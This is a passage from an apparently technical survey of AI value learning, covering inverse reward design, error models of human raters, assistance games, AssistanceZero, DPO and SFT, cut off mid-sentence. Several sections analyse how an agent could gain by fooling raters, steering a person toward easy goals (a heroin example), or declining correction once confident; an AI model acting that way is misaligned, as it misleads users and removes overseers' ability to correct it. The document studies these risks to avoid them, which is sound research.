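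They tested this in simulated grids. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In simple versions, where the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, the method reliably avoided it, and a robot that took the written function literally did much worse. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw sensor features and no lava detector. The method still kept it away from lava when the written function used the raw features. All the methods did worse when the function relied on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, which could mistake lava for the target. The researchers chose the written functions at random or set them by hand instead of asking human designers to write them, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers err in the way the formula assumes.

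The same inference helps with rules that have loopholes. Suppose a designer gives the customer-service assistant 1 point whenever a customer doesn't write back, and tests it only on routine questions, where customers who don't write back are satisfied. Later, some customers stop writing because they have given up. An assistant that takes the rule literally counts these as successes. An assistant using inverse reward design would treat the designer's goal as uncertain, because silence and satisfaction always occurred together in the tests and the designer could have meant to reward either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a version of this with two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, and their robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

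The drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the designer hadn't mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. According to Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018), *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added the option of getting such feedback.

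### How much the formula assumes

A sceptic could reply that almost any act can be written as a choice from some set of options. The conclusions come from the options, the grounding and the error model, which the designer has to supply because the formalism doesn't. Jeon and colleagues had to modify several existing methods to fit the formalism. For example, the original method for inferring preferences from the state of a room adds up the probabilities of the possible pasts. Their version averages the rewards of those pasts and then applies the exponential, which generally gives a different answer. They expect the formalism to apply to many types of feedback, but not all.

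One argument for the Boltzmann formula supposes that a person settles for options that are good enough, and on average falls short of the best available reward by ε. Many patterns of choice fit this description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about the person, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the formula a sensible default for an observer who knows only the average size of someone's errors.

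Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward the mistake loses, but a real evaluator may give extra weight to whatever she saw last or make the same mistake systematically. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes a benchmark that simulates such errors and reports that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from their behaviour.

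One response is to keep the formula and set β more carefully. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, that inferring β avoids this, and that the benefit extends to many known systematic biases. This is an improvement, but it isn't enough if the supervisor never notices when a reply omits a step. A lower β makes the assistant learn less from each of her ratings, but each one still counts as evidence that she doesn't care about the step, so enough of them will convince the assistant that she doesn't.

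### Options she never considered

The table of options above assumes that the system knows what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

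In the example of the two customer replies, a single short reply raised the probability that the supervisor values speed from 0.5 to 0.88. That update assumed she could have sent the thorough reply instead. Suppose the thorough template was missing that day, so the short reply was her only option. Then she would have sent it whatever she valued, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations with randomly generated option sets and measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the true set. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake about the set that they tested. The large losses came when the robot's assumed set included a better option that the person didn't have and left out some of the options she did have. Mean regret in that case was 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. When the assumed set included a better option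 but left out none of hers, mean regret was 0.23.

In one example, the person can show only two routes, both bad, and picks the one that touches slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the route she rejected. It compares her choice with shorter routes that avoid more of the lava, so her choice looks like the worst one available. The robot concludes that she wants a long route with a lot of lava, the opposite of what she wants.

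Freedman and colleagues advise erring on the side of assuming a large set of options. This makes such reversals less likely, but it doesn't prevent the peanut problem, where the robot assumed too many options. They also simulated people who considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot assumed they had considered others too. The best route avoided lava and didn't end at the goal, so the people never showed it, and the robot's regret was 0.67. These worlds are small and artificial, and Freedman and colleagues say that drawing option sets at random is unrealistic, so the pattern of losses matters more than their size.

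Comparisons reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The shopper had both packs in front of her, but a supervisor comparing two long replies may read only the opening of each. She is then choosing between the openings, while the reward model is trained as if she had judged the full replies.

### Whether she is teaching

People also behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish people who just pursue their goal from people who choose actions to teach it. In their example, a robot has to learn from a person whether walking on the grass is allowed. Walking on the pavement is already known to be fine. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

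The robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees a person on the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 per cent. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability rises to 100 per cent, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Mistaking a teacher for someone just walking leaves the robot less sure than it could be, while the opposite mistake can leave it certain of something false.

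Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one to make, in any game where person and robot share a payoff. The proof takes two steps:

- A teacher, by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as someone who is just acting. So a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as an ordinary person with a literal robot.
- A literal robot, by definition, responds in the best possible way to an ordinary person. So that pair does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot that looks for lessons.

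They then used data from sixty people who moved through grids where tiles of some colours cost points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. The literal robot identified the reward function more accurately for both groups, though the difference was not statistically significant for the teachers. This is partly because people with a reason to teach don't always do it. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, that alone didn't make the literal robot more accurate, so people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

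A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with two possible goals and two models of behaviour. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does, but when the models are used to infer the goals, the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125 and the second gives them 0.148. This happens because some of the behaviour fits either goal. The first model has the right frequencies under each goal, but using it leaves the goal uncertain when an act is ambiguous. The second has a wrong frequency that happens to favour the true goal more often. A system that chooses its model of the supervisor by how well it predicts her behaviour can therefore end up worse at inferring what she wants.

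Teaching is probably common in direct supervision, because someone who rates an AI system's outputs usually knows that she is training it. She might mark down an acceptable reply to push the system towards a better one. Milli and Dragan's data come from demonstrations, so they don't show how often raters do this, or whether it is also safer to interpret ratings literally.

### Approval or reward as the final standard

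*Learn policies or goals?* treats IRL as one of many techniques that an approval-directed agent can use to earn approval. Carroll reverses this relationship and describes the other methods as versions of cooperative IRL, which formalises the assistance game. Learning from comparisons becomes a game in which the system repeatedly asks the supervisor to choose between two trajectories and updates its beliefs about the reward. He describes inverse reward design, imitation and debate (in which AI systems argue and a person judges) in the same way. Each side can describe the other's method as a special case of its own, so neither description shows which side is right.

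They part ways when predicted approval and inferred reward conflict. Suppose an assistant is 98 per cent sure that a plan serves the supervisor's goals, and then learns that she would object to it. Its error model is that she objects to 10 per cent of plans that serve her goals and 90 per cent of plans that don't. The objection lowers its confidence to

(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.84

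If the possible gain and loss are equally large, an assistant that maximises the inferred reward treats the objection as a probable slip and goes ahead with the plan, while an approval-directed assistant drops it.

If the error model is right, going ahead despite her objection serves her better on average. But if she objects for a reason that none of its hypotheses includes, the assistant overrides a sound objection, and its calculation does not reveal the mistake. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The approval-directed assistant avoids that mistake but cannot correct for hers, so it will send the reply with the missing step because she would rate it higher.

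Carroll finds the same division in other proposals. Debate assumes that careful human deliberation is as close to aligned behaviour as anyone can get, and tries to create the conditions for it, while cooperative IRL makes the whole interaction depend on a model of how the person acts. The choice of final standard therefore depends on whether the supervisor's considered judgment is more reliable than the best available model of her errors, and the answer could well differ between tasks.

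## The case for inferring the goal while helping

An assistant that treats its supervisor's objections as evidence about her goal can also seek such evidence, for example by asking her before it commits to an action. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and their colleagues argue that a system should keep inferring a person's goal for as long as it is helping her, and should choose its actions partly for what they will reveal about that goal.

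*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple plan of watching a person, inferring her reward function with IRL and then maximising it. The first is that a robot that learns she wants coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that she gets what she wants. The second is that IRL assumes she acts efficiently, as if she were alone, but making coffee quickly in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol does.

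### One reward and two players

The assistance game that they define consists of

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each of the two players, the human H and the robot R
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less

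At the start, chance picks θ. The human sees it and the robot doesn't. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, so both want to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The robot's payoff depends on θ, which it can't see, so it gains from learning about θ whenever that would change what it does. The human gains from teaching the robot because her payoff depends on its actions. Both incentives exist even though the formula has no separate bonus for teaching or learning.

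Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a partially observable decision problem, in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state. So in at least one best pair, the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its probabilities for θ. The robot needs to remember only what the human's past actions imply about her goal. This gives goal inference a bigger role than in Christiano's argument, where it is one strategy among many. But the theorem assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes, and the reduced problem can still be very hard to solve.

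### Working so as to be understood

An example from the 2016 paper shows how teaching can be worthwhile. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value as equally likely. If the human simply works efficiently, she makes two paperclips. All the robot can conclude is that θ is above 0.5. It puts the average at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of

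2 × 0.52 + 90 × 0.52 = 47.84

If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of

1 + 50 = 51

She gives up 0.04 in her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. By the same arithmetic, one of each is her best choice for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that efficient demonstration is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies, and they tell designers to expect users to depart from it to communicate. The robot in this example still does well by interpreting her literally, as an efficient worker, which fits Milli and Dragan's result that the literal reading is safer.

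If the human ignores the robot, watching her for longer may not help the robot infer her goal. A perfectly efficient worker makes two paperclips every time whether θ is 0.52 or 0.95, so the robot can't tell these cases apart even after a thousand rounds. Lazarski (2026), in the Princeton senior thesis *One Step to Alignment*, claims to prove more generally that when a person acts as if she were alone and the robot only watches, there is a limit to what the robot can infer, however rational she is. Lazarski also claims that, under certain structural conditions, a single action can fully identify her goal if she acts to teach and the robot expects her to.

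The second claim relies on stronger assumptions about people than the first. One action chosen from N options can distinguish at most N goals, so one step is enough only when there are no more possible goals than actions. The robot also has to be right that the supervisor is teaching, and Milli and Dragan's experiment suggests it can't rely on being right about this.

### Asking and giving way

Suppose the assistant to the supervisor who answers customers is 60 per cent sure that she would want to give a particular refund. The right decision is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and interrupting her costs 0.1. Then

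- sending the refund is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

So the assistant asks, and in similar cases it will keep asking until it is 95 per cent sure. An assistant that maximises a fixed reward function has no use for the answer, because nothing she says can change that function.

Accepting correction pays for a similar reason. Say the assistant announces the refund and gives her a chance to stop it, and a stopped refund is worth 0. If she stops exactly the refunds she doesn't want, giving her the chance is worth 0.6, against 0.2 for going ahead regardless. If she makes the wrong call with probability e, it is worth

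0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

which is still better than 0.2 as long as e is below 0.4. But when the assistant is 98 per cent sure that she wants the refund, going ahead is worth 0.96 and letting her decide is worth 0.98 − e. An error rate above 2 per cent is then enough for the assistant to prefer not to give her the chance. The incentive to accept correction therefore fades as the assistant becomes confident, which is a problem if it has become confident of something false.

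### Learning first and acting afterwards

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) compare assistance games with reward learning, which includes RLHF, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Reward learning separates learning the reward function from finding a policy that maximises it. In an assistance game, one policy does both, so it can consider how its actions will affect what it learns. They argue that this produces useful behaviour that reward learning agents can't show.

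In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for a busy person and doesn't know which filling she wants. It can make the dough now, because every pie needs dough, and ask about the filling when she is free. A robot that has finished learning her reward function has no reason to put off choosing the filling, since it expects no further information. A robot that learns while helping can also skip questions that wouldn't affect its plans, and learn from what she does in the kitchen as well as from her answers.

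This advantage is clearest against a strict two-stage system, but developers can collect feedback in several rounds. A policy trained on approval of whole conversations could also learn to ask good questions, since the supervisor would presumably rate them highly, and Christiano wants his approval-directed agent to ask questions in unfamiliar territory. The argument is stronger when people rate single replies. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that this kind of training discourages a model from asking for clarification or hedging. They add that it rewards deception because raters can be fooled, whereas an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by fooling anyone because its reward depends on the true θ.

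That last point holds within the model, but developers of a real assistant have to compute its training reward from something. If they use people's judgments, the incentive to fool people returns. Hadfield-Menell also doesn't dismiss direct supervision. He told Filan that supervised learning is a language for specifying goals, and an effective one for labelling images.

For years assistance games had little influence on how developers trained large models. In the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on them from 2017 judges that they were too hard to apply directly to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the default was RLHF, in which no human acts alongside the AI system. Work on the theory continues. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give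 what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the players repeat many times.

### Helping to build an unseen house

Laidlaw and colleagues tackled the problem of scale with a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. The human and the assistant work at the same time in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point when a block is placed or broken correctly and lose 1 when it is done wrongly. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had taken the difficulty of inferring one goal among many as a reason to help people without inferring their goals.

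The experiment is the closest test so far of the question about direct supervision. During training, a program computes the assistant's reward from the true blueprint, so the training signal is better than any human rating. But the assistant never sees the blueprint, so for each new house it has to work out what the human is building from her moves.

The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an assistant alongside a simulated human. The basic version gave no help. They think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it also depended on the human's moves and because even a sensible guess about the house often turned out wrong. Early in training most blocks the assistant placed were mistakes, so it learned to place almost none. It did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own moves and added a term that encouraged correct placement.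 They note that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

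- a probability for each move the assistant could make
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- a probability for each kind of block at each place in the finished house
- a probability for each move the human might make next

The search uses the last two to imagine what would follow from a move. It can't look up the reward, so it averages over the houses that the network thinks likely:

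expected reward = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × P(θ | history)

where the sum runs over goals. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a certain cell should hold stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40 per cent it would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and see what the human builds nearby. After each round of play, training moves the network's predictions towards the true house, the human's actual moves and the choices that the search preferred.

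The researchers then tested the assistants on houses that were not in the training set, again with a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead. A version with no memory of earlier moves made a net contribution of −0.6 per cent of the house, because its mistakes slightly outweighed its help, compared with 25.2 per cent for the full version in the same test. This suggests that the assistant was using the human's past behaviour.

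PPO's failure bears on Christiano's expectation that an agent will infer goals when that helps it earn approval. Inferring the house would have helped a great deal, and the training signal was perfect, but PPO didn't find the strategy. When the researchers also trained the best PPO variant to predict the house, its share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. So an agent may need to be able to plan with its inferences as well as make them. The experiment doesn't show how much planning and inference each contribute, because AssistanceZero adds search during training and goal prediction together, and the search can't run without predicted rewards. A larger PPO run might also have found the strategy eventually.

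Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that copies people. They trained a network to predict a simulated builder's moves over 10,000 episodes, then fine-tuned it on nine episodes in which an expert player helped someone. This imitates the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model. A more realistic simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the SFT assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

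Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They weren't told which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the SFT assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

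This is good evidence that inference during use can make an assistant more helpful, but weaker evidence that it beats direct supervision. The SFT assistant had only nine expert episodes to learn from, while AssistanceZero trained at length with a reward computed from the true goal. There was also no full RLHF baseline. The researchers explain that RLHF for language models usually compares single replies, and that people couldn't judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. But in OpenAI's backflip experiment, people compared short clips of movement, not individual joint movements. A similar comparison of building clips seems possible, although the judge would have to separate the assistant's contribution from the human's.

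### Predicting the builder

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight. Two learned to build the house through reinforcement learning. One used PPO and approximated Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three copied the moves that five real people made in 18 recorded episodes, or in half of those episodes. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding moves but favours those that a copying model predicts a person would make.

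The reward-maximising models predicted people badly. If the researchers' scores use natural logarithms, the PPO model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of about 5 in a million, the AlphaZero model about 1 in 1,000, and the best copying model about 15 per cent. But the copying model was slow because its copying errors accumulated. After ten minutes of building alone, it had completed 41 per cent of the house, compared with 80 per cent for real people and 99 or 100 per cent for the reward-maximising models. The best piKL model predicted people nearly as well as the copying model and completed 75 per cent of the house.

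The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Those that practised with reward-maximising humans were the worst partners for the other simulated humans, while those that practised with piKL humans were generally the best. Assistance games therefore share the general problem of error models, and in this case the usual assumption of near-rational behaviour did poorly. A Boltzmann model with a much lower β might have predicted people better than the one tested, but the best solution used recordings of real behaviour to correct the assumption that people pursue reward.

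### Gaining by steering the answer

An agent that gets more reward when the goal is easy might try to make people appear to have easy goals. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that cooperative IRL has this problem. It specifies little about the human beyond her knowing the reward function, so the agent can choose how to interpret her. If the agent assumes that she is perfectly rational, and it can predict and manipulate her behaviour, it can force her to confirm, through what she says or does, that she wants something easy to provide.

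Christiano and another commenter, jessicata, replied that this can't happen in the usual Bayesian version, because the human's values are already fixed before the agent acts. Her answers can then inform the agent about her values but can't change them. An example from jessicata makes this concrete. The agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin, and that after receiving it or not, she will report her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time. Giving it to her is worth 5 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The agent expects

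0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

and doesn't give it to her. The reports can't rescue the plan. The agent expects her to say that she likes heroin with probability 0.44, which would raise its confidence that she does to 73 per cent, and to say the opposite with probability 0.56, which would lower it to 14 per cent. The average of these is

0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.40

which is where the agent started. No action can make it expect, in advance, to end up more convinced.

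The result changes if the agent predicts her behaviour with one model and interprets it with another. Suppose the first correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, but under the second her reports are still 80 per cent reliable whatever the agent has done. The agent then expects to be 73 per cent sure that she likes heroin after giving it to her, and scores the plan at about +2.3. Jessicata offered a reconstruction like this, and said nobody had advocated such a model. Armstrong said it wasn't quite what he meant. In his version, the agent treats her as fully rational and concludes that she likes heroin whenever someone forces it on her. But he too used separate models for predicting people and working out their values, and Christiano saw no reason to build an agent that way.

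The replies seem right about assistance games as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define them, where θ comes before everything the robot does. Armstrong's worry is stronger for systems that approximate this definition. AssistanceZero, for example, predicts the human's next move and infers her goal with separate network outputs, which needn't agree exactly. Training limits the mismatch by fitting both outputs to the same episodes and scoring the assistant against a blueprint it can't alter, though a developer without a blueprint can't count on that protection.

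### Goals that take shape in conversation

People don't always know in advance what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes from the rewards she receives. The retrospective gives the example of foods like durian, which people can't judge without trying them. The robot's inference becomes much harder because the person's actions depend on her current beliefs about her tastes, and the robot has to track those beliefs too.

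*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) adapts assistance games to language models by replacing θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can change during the conversation. A shopper might begin by asking for cake ingredients, settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

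Nobody can compute the best policy for such a game, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and drops unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the sets two at a time and picks the one that better fits the conversation. GOOD estimates how likely each set is from its record of wins and losses. The agent acts on the sets with consistently good records and can ask about the others.

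One experiment tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. With the right answer among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Ranking is little help, though, when the true goal isn't among the candidates. When the method had to generate its own candidates, which might not include the right answer, it scored 33 per cent, slightly below a model that answered the question directly.

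In simulated shopping, household robot and coding tasks, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. Language models played the users and did most of the judging, but a small check found that human judges ranked the methods similarly. GOOD's large lead on interpretability is weaker evidence, because the scoring deliberately penalised agents that didn't display their goals. Overall, the results modestly support tracking goals explicitly, since several configurations of GOOD had a chance to win.

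Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a more ambitious approach, training a language model in an assistance game from the start. One model would play a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, the two would chat, and another model would judge the outcome against the task, so fooling the user wouldn't help the assistant. In programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for finding and fixing bugs that the user hasn't noticed. The method still depends on the judge being hard to fool and on the simulated users behaving like real ones, and the Minecraft results suggest that making simulated users realistic takes some work.

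Letting goals change also removes the assumption that Christiano and jessicata relied on in answering Armstrong. In the game that Ma and colleagues define, the set of goals can change during the conversation, and the agent gets more reward for satisfying more of them. If its suggestions affect which goals the shopper adopts, a sufficiently far-sighted agent could increase its reward by talking her into several easy ones. GOOD chooses its actions by prompting a language model and doesn't plan ahead to maximise this reward, so it has little incentive to steer her, though an agent that solved the game well would have more.

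## The case for training good behaviour without inferring values

An assistant's users deal with its behaviour and never see what it has inferred about their goals. The inference is at most a means to good behaviour, so developers may be able to skip it and train the policy directly on examples or comparisons.

Training good behaviour without inferring values removes some sources of error. A developer who infers a reward function and then optimises a policy for it can make mistakes at both stages. The second stage also makes mistakes from the first worse, because optimising for high reward favours outputs that the reward function overrates.

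A system can learn about people without being trained to infer their goals. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but shouldn't assert it half the time. The model already contains this knowledge, and human comparisons of its responses may be enough to select the behaviour people want.

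### Turning comparisons into a policy

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. In this formula β is the price of moving, and has nothing to do with the supervisor's reliability. The policy that maximises the expression has a known form:

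π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

It takes the old probability of each response and scales it up if the reward is high. Z(x) is the sum of the scaled values over every possible response, and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Estimating it for a language model is expensive, which is why developers usually find the policy by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

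r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. When the supervisor compares two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the two models' probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy itself to make the supervisor's recorded choices as probable as possible.

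Take the short reply A and the thorough reply B again, with β = 0.5 and a starting model that prefers B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before training | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability before × exp(reward / β) | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Probability after training | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| β log(after / before) | 0.59 | −0.41 |

Z is 1.48 + 0.80 = 2.28, and β log Z is 0.41. Adding 0.41 to the bottom row gives back the rewards of 1 and 0, but the gap between the two entries is 1 with or without it. DPO works in the other direction, starting from the supervisor's preferences without being given the rewards. Here the supervisor might prefer A in 73 per cent of comparisons. Before training, the gap is 0, so the predicted figure is 50 per cent. Training raises the probability of A to 0.65, which makes the gap 1 and the prediction 73 per cent.

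In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. They also proved that DPO loses no generality in principle, because every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the form DPO uses, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the equivalence is exact for a policy that can set every probability separately, but that a model with fewer adjustable parameters can express only some of the possible reward functions.

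### A reward, but whose?

The identity gives a formula for a reward function under which a policy trained with DPO is the best policy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the formula gives such a reward function for any policy, including one trained on preferences decided by coin flips.

The answer also depends on the starting model. Suppose the final policy still gives A a probability of 0.65 and B 0.35, but the starting model gave A 0.80 and B 0.20. The gap is then −0.39, so the same behaviour implies that B is the better reply. Nobody can work out what a policy was trained to value from its behaviour alone, even under the assumptions of DPO.

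Whether the reward matches the supervisor's values depends on her comparisons and on how training interprets them. DPO interprets them with the Bradley-Terry formula, as ordinary reward modelling does. If she fails to notice that a reply omits a step, DPO will make such replies more likely. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumptions about the supervisor's errors, so someone who prefers to train policies directly still has to answer Jeon and colleagues' argument that feedback needs interpreting.

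### The reward inside an imitator

An imitator can contain the same number as an IRL system without using it, although imitation seems further from IRL because copying someone's replies involves no comparison and no reward. The earlier imitator sends A 88 per cent of the time because the supervisor does. The logarithms of its two probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, differ by about 2. This difference equals the gap in β times reward that the Boltzmann formula would infer from the supervisor's behaviour.

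*Beyond Imitation* proves a general version of this for SFT. The proof treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and the text so far as the situation s. Each possible next token a has a long-run value Q(s, a), and the situation has a value V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). If the model chooses tokens in a Boltzmann-rational way, then

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

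where s′ is the text with the new token added. When the logarithms are summed over a whole reply, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next token. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Maximising the probability of the demonstrated replies therefore turns out to be the same problem as inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method that searches over long-run values instead of rewards. The proof assumes that later rewards count in full and that the IRL method places no extra penalty on the reward function.

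A second theorem bounds the error in the recovered reward by the error in the policy, but it gives limited assurance. Unlike the first, its proof requires a strong penalty on the reward function. The "correct" reward in this proof is also the one that minimises the penalty, and which reward does so depends on the penalty rather than on the demonstrator's behaviour.

The researchers then use a recovered reward to train the model further. They can't simply reward each token by its log-probability, because log-probabilities are never positive, so the model would gain by stopping early. They subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through SFT:

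reward = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the researchers change the multiplier in a correct solution to 2.2. The wrong digit gets a low reward, while most of the surrounding tokens keep their original rewards. Across four models and three benchmarks, the further training gave win rates of 55 to 67 per cent against the SFT model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the subtraction, they were 40 to 51 per cent. So the demonstrations contained useful information that SFT had not fully used. But the reward that worked measures what the second half of training changed, which is not a close measure of what the demonstrators valued.

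Developers who use SFT have been doing one version of IRL all along, with the error model fixed at Boltzmann rationality. But researchers who want IRL usually want to change the error model, keep track of uncertainty about the person's goals, and pursue those goals better than she does, and SFT offers none of these. If the supervisor leaves out a safety warning in 12 per cent of her replies because she is in a hurry, the implicit reward gives the omission whatever value would lead a Boltzmann-rational person to leave it out 12 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the equivalence whether a different error model would do better, because every combination of reward and error model that reproduces the 12 per cent fits her behaviour equally well.

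### Helping without knowing the goal

A system trained on comparisons and examples still learns what kind of help someone wants. A more radical proposal is to do without even this information, and to help people by increasing their influence over what happens next. One motive is a worry about direct supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for short-term user satisfaction may undermine their users' long-term empowerment.

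Empowerment here is a technical term for how much a person's actions determine the future. Suppose a person comes to a fork and goes left or right equally often. If both paths are clear, her choice determines where she ends up, and the mutual information between her action and the outcome is 1 bit. If crates block both paths, she ends up in the same place whatever she does, and the mutual information is 0. An assistant that maximises her empowerment clears the crates without needing to know where she is going.

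Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, have the assistant maximise

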